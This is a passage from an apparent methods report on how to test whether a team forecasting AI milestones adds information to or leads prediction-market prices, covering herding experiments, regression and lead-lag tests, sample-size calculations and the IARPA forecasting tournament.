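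Anchoring requires no such calculation. People start from a number on the screen and adjust too little. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, use a simple formula for how far a trader's belief moves towards the price:

revised belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × own belief

If λ is 0.5, a trader who would have said 60% says 50% when the price is 40%. The same formula describes a trader who sensibly learns from a well-informed price. To tell herding from learning, a researcher needs a price that moved without any new information.

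Experts can also have reasons to exaggerate their differences, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a model of forecasting contests. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance, and ten contestants will share a $1,000 prize equally among those who call it correctly. If the other nine say yes, the tenth can expect $60 from saying yes (60% of $100) and $400 from saying no (40% of $1,000). The tenth therefore does better by saying no, even while believing that yes is more likely. Commentators who hope to be the only one who saw a breakthrough coming have a similar incentive. So do forecasters on sites that give prizes for the best rank, even if the sites calculate ranks from Brier scores, which otherwise reward honesty.

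### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and answered each one five times. They earned money for answers within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, they saw no information about others' answers on two questions, the group's average on two, and everyone's answers on the other two.

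Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw others' answers, their own converged, but the group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range. To measure this, they counted the answers above and below the truth and took the smaller number, which is at most six in a group of twelve. This number was about one lower when students saw others' answers. The students nevertheless became more confident.

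Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about social influence. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralized network in which everyone had the same number of contacts, or a centralized network in which a few people had far more influence than the rest. In the decentralized networks, seeing others' estimates made the group's average more accurate, even though the estimates became more alike. In the centralized networks, the average was as likely to get worse as to get better, because it followed the people at the centre.

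Influence can improve a group's average forecast when better-informed members are harder to sway and nobody else dominates. In an invented example, a model will score 60 on a benchmark, and Ana, Ben and Carla forecast 60, 40 and 20, an average of 40. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, their forecasts become 45, 40 and 35, and the average is still 40. If Ana has better evidence and moves only a fifth of the way, while the others still move halfway, her forecast becomes 54 and the average rises to 43. If everyone moves halfway but Ana and Ben can see only Carla's forecast, the average falls to 35.

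These two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A group's average beats its typical member by more when the answers differ more, as it does when a team's forecast is averaged with a market's. If the answers converge while the group's error stays the same, the members must on average have become more accurate, and a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's answer. The group error in Zurich did fall slightly, though partly by accident. The true number of murders was 198 and the typical answer was too low, but a few huge guesses raised the plain average to 838. Showing students that average pulled their answers up towards the truth.

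The effect of social influence also depends on how people's first answers are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first answers were enormous, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because this diluted the extreme answers. When answers were spread evenly, equal influence worked better. Forecasts of how many years away a milestone is often have a long tail, since some people say centuries. Probabilities can't have such a tail, so the finding may not extend to yes/no questions.

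*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Zhi Da and Xing Huang, 2020) studies Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. It reports that users who viewed more information on the site, including others' forecasts, made better forecasts but relied less on their own evidence. The average forecast got worse because it left out some of that evidence. When the site hid the shared information for randomly selected stocks and users, the average forecasts were more accurate. Estimize adopted this blind design in November 2015.

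Much of the disagreement probably comes from when people saw others' forecasts. In the laboratory experiments, everyone answered alone first, so the group had already collected each person's evidence before anyone saw the other answers. On Estimize, people could see the consensus before making their first forecast. AI forecasters are usually in the same position, because they can easily look up a market price or crowd median when they first think about a question.

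Discussion is also riskier when many people share the same misconception. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* had people exchange answers anonymously over several rounds and found that a group's final accuracy depended heavily on how likely its members were to be confidently wrong. On a question like the 2025 Olympiad gold, to which a panel of experts gave an 8.6% chance, sharing forecasts might only have made people surer that it would not happen.

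### Random trades on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi created price changes that carried no information. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 yes/no markets on the play-money site Manifold, many of them about AI. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price five points by buying Yes, lower it five points by buying No, or leave it alone. Each price change cost at most about $2, at the rate at which users could convert play money into charitable donations. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank slowly.

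| Time since the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of a meaningless price change remained after two months. In an earlier experiment with bets on horse races, the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. But the researcher cancelled those bets after about 12 minutes, and regular bettors probably agree more closely on a horse's chances than traders do on an AI milestone.

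Some of this persistence would occur without herding. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, eleven traders ignored the price when forming their beliefs, yet prices went only 40% of the way back because cautious traders with limited money did not bet enough to undo the push. Some evidence suggests that traders also learned from the false price. Where traders could also consult a Metaculus forecast on the same question, prices went 47% of the way back within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. But only 9% of the markets had a matching Metaculus question, and the difference is only weakly significant.

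The markets were also small, with 27 traders on average. Those with more traders recovered faster, but even in the top quarter by number of traders, prices went back only 37% of the way in a week. A follow-up in 110 markets that paid out in cash, where four-point pushes cost $15.72 on average, found the same pattern over six days. These results don't show how long a random push would last in a contract with millions of dollars at stake. They do suggest that one careless or mischievous trade in a thinly traded AI contract can distort the crowd forecast for weeks, and that a small team that copied the price would copy the error.

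### A test for herding

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, proposed a test that needs only forecasts, outcomes and the consensus at the time of each forecast. An honest forecaster whose number is the middle of their expectations should be too high half the time and too low half the time. Suppose the consensus for a benchmark score is 60, and a forecaster privately expects 70 but reports 65 to stay closer to the others. The result is then more likely than not to exceed 65. The test statistic is:

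S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low)

S averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high and the share of forecasts below it that were too low. It is 0.5 when forecasters are honest, lower when they herd, and higher when they exaggerate their differences from the consensus. If 16 of 40 forecasts above the consensus were too high and 18 of 40 below it were too low, S is ½ × (0.40 + 0.45) = 0.425, which suggests herding. With only 80 forecasts, however, honest forecasters could easily produce that number by chance.

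The evidence from finance is mixed. Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus when forecasting earnings. *Do Analysts Herd?* found the opposite for stock recommendations. Prices react more strongly when an analyst moves away from the consensus, which suggests that investors expect analysts to stay close to it. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, tested forecasters of nine currencies individually. In a regression-based test, 51% showed neither pattern, 31% exaggerated and 18% herded. A different test, which checked whether forecasters later revised towards the consensus, suggested herding in 86% of cases. That figure fell to 44% when the test used an older consensus that forecasters had certainly been able to see.

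On AI questions, the test would need numerical forecasts, such as a benchmark score on a fixed date, because it fails on yes/no questions. Suppose the consensus is 50% and honest, well-calibrated forecasters say either 70% or 30%. A 70% forecast is "too high" whenever the answer is no, which is 30% of the time, and a 30% forecast is "too low" equally often. S is then 0.3, which wrongly suggests herding. The regression version avoids this by checking whether outcomes tend to fall further from the consensus than the forecasts did.

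Both versions need records of what each person had seen. A forecaster who never saw the consensus couldn't have used the evidence in it, so they will look like someone exaggerating. Telling a true S of 0.45 from 0.5 with 80% reliability would also take about 780 independent forecasts. Many AI questions wouldn't count toward that total, because when a new model beats everyone's forecast, the two shares are 0 and 1, which average exactly 0.5 whether or not anyone herded. Monthly forecasts of leaderboard scores would suit the test much better than one-off milestones.

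### Shared sources on AI questions, and what to do about them

AI experts, users of forecasting sites and traders can agree without copying each other, because they read the same trend charts. If a market, a poll and an expert all give a 70% probability based on the same chart, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the chart alone.

Forecasters and traders also read each other's estimates. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, examined 44,976 price jumps of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading. News articles quoted a market's odds about 33% more often in the days after such a jump. The same news may have caused both the jump and the articles, but either way the price reaches experts who never visit the exchange. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasts by people and AI models, forecasters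 can see the market price on some questions, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that the price is right.

Company announcements are another source that forecasters and traders share. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. These markets resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Traders knew little beyond the person's plan, and much of the eventual correction came from the person's own trades. Outsiders who forecast an AI release from a company's stated schedule have a similar problem.

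The easiest remedy is for team members to record a forecast, with reasons, before any discussion. They can then exchange numbers anonymously and revise, which limits the influence of whoever talks most. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier research in which such feedback, whether statistics or arguments, improved accuracy. The organiser can score the two rounds separately, though a team with twenty resolved questions will wait years to learn which is better. Recording forecasts first also doesn't remove the influence of news that members have already read. A team could assign them different sources, but each member would then forecast with less information.

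Forecasting sites can hide the crowd forecast until a user has submitted their own, or for a fixed period after a question opens. The Estimize experiments support hiding it, although individual forecasts became less accurate. A fixed blackout also leaves the public without a forecast, possibly during the weeks when a new model makes one most useful. The blackout does little to reduce herding if Polymarket lists the same question, and an exchange can't hide its own price because traders need to see it.

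## Testing whether a team adds information or moves first

Once a team has recorded its forecasts without seeing the market price, an organiser can test whether the team knows something traders don't, and whether it reaches its view before they do. These need different tests, and a team can pass one and fail the other.

### Regressing outcomes on both forecasts

The usual test for added information is a logistic regression, which fits the odds of a yes/no outcome to one or more numbers. The organiser collects settled questions, notes the market price and the team's forecast at the same moment on each, and fits:

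log-odds of Yes = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the price) + *c* × (log-odds of the team's forecast)

If the price is well calibrated and already reflects everything the team knows, *b* should be close to 1 and both *a* and *c* close to 0. A *c* clearly above zero means the team adds information. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5. When the price is 30% and the team says 60%, the combined forecast is 40%. Because *b* and *c* sum to more than 1, the regression also extremizes, pushing forecasts away from a base rate set by *a*.

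Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, ran a similar regression on two recession models. One model turned economic data into yes/no warning signals and the other used the same data unchanged. For forecasts three months ahead, the coefficient was 0.630 on the warning-signal model and 0.003 on the other, so the second model added almost nothing. Only 36 of the 420 months tested were recession months, and they came from four recessions, so one lucky call could change the coefficients considerably. A test on AI milestones would have the same weakness if a handful of model releases settled most of its questions.

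Economists say that one forecast encompasses another when adding the second does not improve the first. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) compares three regressions that test for this. They come from Chong and Hendry (1986), *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (Fair and Shiller, 1990), and Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998). All three use the forecasts themselves instead of their log-odds, but they differ in how they restrict the coefficient on the price. In the table, the price's error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the price.

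| Version | What the organiser regresses | Weight on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and Shiller | The outcome on the price and the team's forecast | Free |
| Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold | The price's error on the gap between team and price | 1 minus the team's weight |
| Chong and Hendry | The price's error on the team's forecast | Fixed at 1 |

The choice of regression matters when the price is biased. Suppose AI contracts priced at 40% come true 30% of the time, and those priced at 60% come true 70% of the time. A team with no information of its own about AI takes each price and roughly doubles its distance from 50%. The team gets a positive weight in the Chong–Hendry and Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold regressions because it has corrected the bias. It gets zero weight in the Fair–Shiller regression, where the price gets a weight of 2 and leaves nothing for the team's forecasts to explain.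 The correction is useful to anyone who takes prices at face value, but it requires no knowledge about AI.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, found that prices in political contracts stay too close to 50%, while prices in weather contracts near settlement are too far from it. An organiser therefore can't assume that a standard correction will work for AI contracts.

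Clements and Harvey found that the three tests agree when both forecasts come from properly fitted statistical models, but can disagree when forecasters use their information inefficiently, as people usually do. This is a reason to use the Fair–Shiller version for a human team. The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold version has fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when there are few questions.

A simple form of the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test can also be calculated by hand. For each question, the price's error (the outcome, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, minus the price) is multiplied by the team's forecast minus the price, and the products are averaged. A positive average means that the team tends to depart from the price in the right direction. In the earlier invented example of three AI questions, the prices were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.30, the team's forecasts were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and the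 outcomes were Yes, No and Yes. The products are −0.09, −0.06 and +0.28, which average +0.043. The best weight on the team is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared gaps between the team's forecasts and the prices, which is 0.13/0.34, or 38%, even though the team scored worse than the market.

### Testing the difference in scores

To find out whether a team beats the market outright, an organiser can use the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The organiser subtracts the team's squared error from the market's on each question, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of that average. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance. In the three-question example, the differences are −0.27, −0.21 and +0.40. Their average is −0.027 and its standard error is 0.21, so the result is about −0.1, which is too small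 to show a difference.

Pairing the scores removes much of the noise from question difficulty, since a result that surprises everyone worsens both scores. The test suits comparing a team with a market because it was designed to compare forecasts, though much later work has used it to compare models (Diebold, 2015, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*).

A team that forecasts six months ahead every month will make six forecasts before it learns the first result, so one surprise affects several in a row. The usual remedy estimates how the differences correlate over time and adjusts the standard error. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and found that this method gave an impossible negative variance about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over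 40% of the time with eight. An AI team with a year or two of monthly forecasts has a similarly small sample. Treating a negative variance as zero makes any difference look infinitely significant. In the paper's simulations, a newer test by Coroneo and Iacone, which cannot produce negative variances, worked best.

### How many questions the tests need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the score-difference test needs about this many independent questions:

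*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences / average difference)²

If the average Brier gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.15, *n* is 7.84 × 56.25, or about 440. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples *n* to about 1,760.

An average advantage of 0.02 is large. On questions near 50%, the standard deviation of the difference in scores is about equal to the gap between the two forecasts, so a standard deviation of 0.15 means the team disagrees with the market by 15 points each time. If the team were exactly right on all of these questions, its average advantage would be 0.15², or 0.0225. A team with an advantage of 0.02 is therefore within about one point of the true chance on every question, while the market is off by 14. Luck could still hide an advantage this large for hundreds of questions.

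Testing whether a team adds information takes far fewer questions. With the same disagreements and the same edge, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test needs only about 100. The score-difference test has to rule out that the truth is halfway between the team's forecast and the market price, which would make them equally accurate. The test for added information has to rule out that the truth is at the market price, which is twice as far from the team's forecast, so it needs a quarter as many questions. The table shows this for a team that is exactly right, on questions near 50%.

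| Gap between team and price | Questions to show that the team beats the price | Questions to show that it adds information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 785 | 196 |
| 15 points | 349 | 87 |
| 20 points | 196 | 49 |
| 30 points | 87 | 22 |

If the truth is halfway between the team's forecasts and the market's, the team is no better than the market, and a score-difference test will never find an advantage. A test for added information would still detect the team's contribution after about 350 questions if the two forecasts differed by 15 points.

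All these figures assume independent questions. If a new model settles a batch of AI contracts and the team was more optimistic than the market on all of them, the team beats the market on all of them at once. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3 between the score differences within a batch, each question counts as 1/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 0.27, of an independent one. The test that needed 440 questions now needs about 1,600, and the 64 AI questions in Metaculus's review of its record would count as about 17. The correlation is lower when a team is above the market on some questions in a batch and below it on others, because a surprise then improves some of its scores and worsens the rest.

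Asking the same question on several dates adds forecasts but no new outcomes. A team that forecasts 50 contracts every week for a year has 2,600 forecasts and at most 50 outcomes.

### What temperature markets add to public forecasts

Crosier's study of Kalshi's contracts on the next day's high temperature is a good model for an AI test, although it tests whether the market adds information to expert forecasts instead of the reverse. Each city has contracts on ranges such as 82–83°F. Crosier turned their prices into a probability distribution and used its average as the market's forecast.

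The market beat the best single public forecast, the US government's National Blend of Models, by about 10%, but traders can read every public forecast and may simply combine them. Crosier's most useful step was to compare the market with a combination of six public forecasts too, re-estimating its weights every day using only earlier days. Against this combination the market's lead shrank to 3.1% at the end of the first hour of trading, 4.3% that evening and 3.0% the next morning. Against a plain average of the six, the lead in the first hour was 2.1%. So most of the market's advantage over the best single forecast came from using public information well, and a few percent came from something the public forecasts lacked. An AI team that beats Polymarket might likewise only be combining it with Metaculus, so the regression should include every forecast that the team could have read.

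The result also depended on which prices Crosier counted. The study dropped markets with a gap of more than 50 cents between bid and ask, fewer than three quoted ranges, or prices that added up to far more or less than a dollar. These rules removed 14% of the observations. With those observations included, the leads over the combined public forecast were 1.9%, 3.2% and 0.7%, and the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

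Neighbouring cities often share the same weather, so their forecast errors are related. The data contain 7,590 combinations of city and day, but Crosier averaged the score differences across cities and tested one number per date, which leaves about 1,700 observations. The standard errors also allow for runs of similar days. An AI study could group its data by major model release in the same way and test one number per release.

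Crosier also tested which forecast moves first. When the National Blend issued a new version, it had usually moved towards the existing market price. The gap between the two was typically 1.49°F, and one update closed 0.063°F of it. A typical revision to the Blend was 0.43°F, and the market then moved 0.016°F in the same direction. Crosier describes this as the Blend moving four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards the Blend. The difference arises mostly because the gaps were larger than the revisions, since the two responses were almost the same per degree (0.042 and 0.037).

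The Blend comes from weather models rather than Kalshi prices, so the market's lead doesn't mean traders influenced it. Both were probably reacting to the same weather, and traders were quicker. The study gives little guidance on how large an AI team's edge might be, since the study's contracts settle every day and many AI contracts take months. Brown (2026), in *Prediction markets might already be the best source for today's weather forecast*, reported a similar advantage on another exchange after one week of tracking, but Brown works for Interactive Brokers, which offers those markets.

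### Testing whether one forecast leads another

The standard lead-lag test takes its name from the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values help to predict the other's future, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. The first step is to convert both forecasts to log-odds, because a move from 2% to 3% can be as important as a move from 20% to 30%. In log-odds these are changes of 0.42 and 0.54, while in percentage points one is ten times the other. The second step is to take changes rather than levels if the series wanders, since two wandering series often look related by chance. The analyst then fits:

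change in the price today = constant + its own recent changes + β × the team's recent changes

If the β values for the team's recent changes are jointly different from zero, the team leads the price. The analyst repeats the regression with the roles swapped, because the price can also lead the team.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Risk Manager*, applied this test to pairs of Kalshi contracts on economic events and then checked whether the relationships lasted. They looked for pairs in which one contract's daily changes predicted the other's, trying lags of one to five days and both directions. In each 60-day window they kept the 20 strongest pairs. Over the next 30 days, they tested a simple rule of buying or selling the second contract after the first one moved and holding it for a week. Across 18 periods, the rule made money on 51.4% of trades. For other holding times, from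 one day to three weeks, the share ranged from 44.7% to 56.0%. Although the pairs had strong statistical support when they were selected, they had almost no predictive value afterward.

The number of comparisons explains much of this. Fifty contracts form 2,450 ordered pairs, and trying five lags on each gives 12,250 tests. At the 1% level, about 120 would look significant even if no contract led any other. Kim and colleagues also asked a language model which of the 100 strongest pairs had a plausible economic explanation. Keeping the 20 most plausible raised the share of winning trades to 54.5% and nearly halved the average loss. They also looked only at trades after May 2024, to keep the language model from using outcomes it had already learned. On those trades, the shares of winning trades with and without the model's selection were nearly identical (62.1% and 61.8%, in either order),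 though the selection still reduced losses.

An AI team usually has one market to compare itself with, so the problem should be smaller, but it returns if the organiser tests every member, lag and contract and reports the best result. The organiser should choose the lag and the list of contracts before looking at the data, then check the result on data from later months.

### Why a slow forecaster looks like a follower

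Prices move constantly, but most teams update weekly or monthly. Suppose a price rises from 20% to 50% over 30 days, one point a day, and the team publishes 20% at the start and 50% at the end. A daily Granger test will find that the price leads the team, even if every member had concluded on the second day that the chance was 50%. The fix is to compare the two only on days when the team updates, and ask what happens to the gap between them by the next update:

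- next price − current price = constant + β × (team − current price)
- next team forecast − current team forecast = constant + γ × (price − current team forecast)

Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, so by the next update the price closes 30% of the gap between them and the team closes 10%. If the price is 30%, the team says 50%, and nothing else happens, they will eventually meet at 45%, because the final value gives the team a weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

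Joel Hasbrouck's information share, a measure from stock market research, builds on this idea. Two prices for the same thing can't drift apart forever, so they share a long-run value. The information share is the fraction of the movement in that value that comes from surprises in each price. A series has a large share if the other follows it and its own surprises are large. If the team's surprises are half the size of the market's and unrelated to them, a 75% weight gives the team an information share of 69%. When the surprises are correlated, analysts can't tell which series the shared part belongs to, so they give a lower and an upper bound.

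*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) measured information shares for nine betting venues during the 2024 US presidential election. Its results give several reasons for caution in applying the method to a team. The bookmaker Everygame changed its odds in only 0.1% of five-minute intervals, yet it received an information share of 21% because its rare catch-up jumps looked like large surprises. Aktuğ and Torul treated this as an error and left Everygame out of their main results. Polymarket's share was 43% with five-minute data and 12% with hourly data. With all seven venues that covered the whole period, the 90% confidence interval for Polymarket's share ran from 1.8% to 84.4%, despite more than 16,000 observations.

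A team that updates once a month is much more like Everygame than Polymarket. An information share would make sense only for a team that posts a running forecast and revises it whenever news arrives. For most teams the two gap regressions are safer, but they still need dozens of updates to produce a usable result.

### Prices that fall towards a deadline

AI contracts often ask whether something will happen by a given date, and the price should fall as time passes without it. If a milestone has a steady 5% chance of happening each month, the chance of it happening within 12 months is 46%. After six months without it, the chance of it happening by the deadline is 26%. If a team posted 46% in January and hasn't updated it, the forecast looks badly out of date by July, even though the team has learned nothing that would change its monthly estimate. In a lead-lag test, the price would appear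 to lead the team's forecast down.

The organiser can avoid this by converting both forecasts to a monthly chance. In the example, 46% with 12 months left and 26% with six months left both come to about 5% a month. A team can state its monthly chance and use a spreadsheet to calculate the probability for each date. The conversion assumes the chance is the same every month, so it fails for a contest result or a scheduled announcement, where nearly all the probability falls on one day.

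Log-odds magnify small price moves near 0% and 100%. A move from 1 to 2 cents is the smallest step on many contracts, but in log-odds it is 0.70, more than 17 times the size of a move from 50 to 51 cents. A few traders can therefore cause a change that looks like major news. It is sensible to leave prices below about 3% and above 97% out of lead-lag tests, as long as the organiser sets the cutoff in advance.

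Stale prices can make a team look early. If a thin AI contract last traded on Monday, a benchmark result came out on Wednesday and the team updated its forecast on Thursday, last-trade prices will show the team moving first, although nobody may have tried to trade in between. The midpoint between the bid and the ask is a better measure if both are recent and fairly close together.

### Event studies, and leading the price without leading the truth

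An event study measures how a price changes after an event, such as a team publishing its forecast. The organiser records the price just before publication and again after an hour, a day and a week. If a contract trades at 30%, the team publishes 50%, and a day later the price is 36%, the price has closed 30% of the gap. Averaging this over many publications shows how far prices tend to move toward the team's forecasts.

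The test's timing needs care because prices often take a while to reflect news. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information*, studied Kalshi contracts on 1,438 US basketball games, where the score and the clock give a good estimate of each team's chance of winning at any moment. When that chance changed, the price moved in the same direction within a minute, but only by about 64% as much. The remaining gap predicted further price movement over the next several minutes. Prices of thinly traded contracts adjusted less fully, especially after dramatic plays. The later movement was too small to profit from after paying the bid-ask spread.

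Suppose a new benchmark result on Monday justifies raising an AI contract by 20 points, and traders initially respond at the same rate. The price rises 13 points on Monday. On Tuesday an expert team publishes a higher forecast based on the same result, and the price rises the other 7 points over the following week. An event study would attribute those 7 points to the team, although the price would have risen anyway. AI contracts have no score and clock from which to calculate the right price, so the organiser can't simply subtract the effect of the news. Trades by people with inside information add to the difficulty because they can move a price just before an announcement, as may have happened before OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

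A team can also move prices without being right. Suppose a famous team publishes 50% for contracts trading at 30%, and the prices then rise to 45%. If only 30% of those events happen, the team led the prices but made them less accurate. An unknown team might also publish 50% for contracts trading at 30% and not move the prices, but half of those events might happen. Its forecasts would have added information that the prices lacked, and its coefficient in the regression on outcomes would be positive.

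The regression should use the market price from just before the team publishes its forecast. If a well-informed team publishes 50% and traders immediately move the price to 50%, a regression using the later price would show that the team adds nothing, even though it supplied all the information. Using the earlier price allows the regression to measure the team's contribution.

A price can stay at its new level even when the trade that moved it carried no information. Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades on Manifold, and more than half of each resulting price change remained two months later. We can therefore judge whether a team knew something only by outcomes.

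### A design for an AI team and a market

An organiser could combine these tests in one study. The organiser would first write a rule for choosing contracts, which might include every AI capability contract on Polymarket or Kalshi that settles within six months and has a gap of no more than 6 cents between bid and ask on the first Monday of the month. The organiser can choose contracts because the team disagrees with the price, which reduces the number of contracts needed, but the rule has to include that criterion before the study starts.

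Team members then forecast the contract as written, including its settlement source and deadline. On the 2025 Olympiad contracts, a team forecasting the AI's mathematical performance and a trader forecasting its certification could both have been right, so comparing them would have measured how differently they read the contract rather than how much each knew. Members can also record a probability for the milestone itself, which is useful to readers but doesn't belong in the test.

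To reduce herding, members forecast before seeing the price, then revise after seeing it. The system records the time of each forecast to the minute, along with the bid, ask and midpoint. The first forecast shows how well the team does without the price, and the second shows whether it can use the price well.

To separate the team's influence from its foresight, the organiser tosses a coin for each group of related contracts to decide whether to publish the team's forecasts at once or seal them until the contracts settle. Traders can't respond to a sealed forecast, so if they move prices towards it, they have reached the team's view later on their own. Any extra movement towards the published forecasts is the team's influence. If the published forecasts help traders, prices on those contracts should also become more accurate than prices on the sealed ones, though detecting this would take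 many more contracts. Because the assignment is random, slow reactions to earlier news should affect published and sealed contracts equally.

For the main test, the organiser can use thousands of old contracts of a similar length to estimate how the price's log-odds relate to outcomes. The organiser can then hold that relationship fixed and use the AI questions only to estimate the weight on the team. This keeps the team from getting credit for an ordinary pricing bias and leaves one coefficient to estimate instead of three. Older contracts on politics or sport may have different biases from AI contracts, so the organiser should also report the results when all three coefficients are estimated from the AI questions.

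The organiser should cluster errors by underlying development. Contracts settled by the same model release belong in one cluster, as do contracts on different thresholds of the same benchmark. The simplest method is to average the results within each cluster and test the averages, as Crosier did for dates. With fewer than about 20 clusters, ordinary standard errors are unreliable. The organiser can instead randomly flip the signs of the cluster averages thousands of times and count how often this gives a result as large as the real one.

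A team that forecasts 60 contracts a year, in batches of five with a correlation of 0.3, has the equivalent of 27 independent questions a year. With 15-point disagreements and a Brier advantage of 0.02, it would need three to four years to show that it adds information and about 16 years to show that it beats the market. Contracts on numerical results could shorten this considerably. A set of contracts covering ranges of the top benchmark score in December, like Kalshi's temperature ranges, would show how far off the team and the market were, while a single yes/no contract shows only whether the score passed a threshold.

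## Randomised tournaments comparing markets, polls and selected forecasters

A small team forecasting AI milestones would need years to collect enough settled questions to compare itself with a market. The IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015 had nearly 500 questions and thousands of forecasters, and the winning team ran controlled experiments throughout. The questions covered world politics and economics rather than AI, but these experiments are the most direct test of small selected groups against larger crowds.

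Five university-based groups competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. IARPA scored every group's forecasts daily, so groups gained by reaching the right answer early. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the best methods of the winner, the Good Judgment Project, were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, but some questions were easy, such as whether Iran would abolish its presidency within a few months. Recruiting also mattered. *ACE Forecasting*, a US government account of the programme, reports that four of the five groups struggled to find and keep enough people because forecasting took about an hour a week.

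### The experimental groups

The Good Judgment Project divided its volunteers among several ways of forecasting, which changed over the four nine-month seasons.

| Group | Seasons |
|---|---|
| Polls in which people forecast alone | 1–4 |
| Polls in which people forecast in teams | 1–4 |
| Team polls of superforecasters | 2–4 |
| Order-book markets | 2–3 |
| Markets with an automated market maker | 3–4 |
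| Automated market for superforecasters | 4 |

Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and completed about two hours of tests and an hour of training. Those who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift card of $150 to $250, whatever their accuracy. Team members could share information, but each posted their own probability. The project chose each season's new superforecasters by Brier score in the polls and by profit in the markets.

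### Order books and automated market makers

All the markets used play money. Each trader began with $10,000, and a contract paid $100 if the event happened. In the order-book markets, traders traded with each other.

The other markets used an automated market maker designed by the economist Robin Hanson. It calculated the price of a Yes contract from the number of Yes shares (*y*) and No shares (*n*) that traders had bought:

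price of Yes = $100 × e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The number *b* controls how far each purchase moves the price. The project set it at 250. Buying 100 Yes shares in a new market then raises the price from $50 to $59.87, at an average cost of about $55 a share.

This formula rewards honest forecasts in the same way as the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price from 50% to 60% and holds the shares gains about $4,560 if the event happens and loses about $5,580 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 60% maximises their expected profit by stopping at 60%. The operator covers the program's losses, which can reach *b* × ln 2 × $100, or about $17,300, on each question.

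A large *b* also makes prices respond less to each trade. A trader who spent the whole $10,000 on one new question could move the price only from 50% to 66%, however strong their evidence was.

In the third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either automated markets or order books. On 147 questions, the automated markets had an average Brier score of 0.211 and the order books 0.245 (all scores from this tournament, here and below, are on the 0-to-2 scale). The order books did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened, and the two were almost level just before questions settled. The researchers had not designed the experiment to explain the gap, and the link with the number of traders was weak (a correlation of 0.17).

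Polymarket and Kalshi mostly match traders through order books, and many AI contracts attract little trading. A team that beats the price of such a contract may have beaten a thin order book rather than the combined judgment of well-informed traders.

### Markets against polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to order-book markets, individual polls or team polls to forecast 261 events over two seasons. In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then extremized the average (moved it closer to 0% or 100%).

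The team polls' advantage over the market was largest at the start of long questions, and by the last few weeks before settlement the two were about equally accurate. One possible reason is that traders preferred to put their limited play money into questions that would pay out soon.

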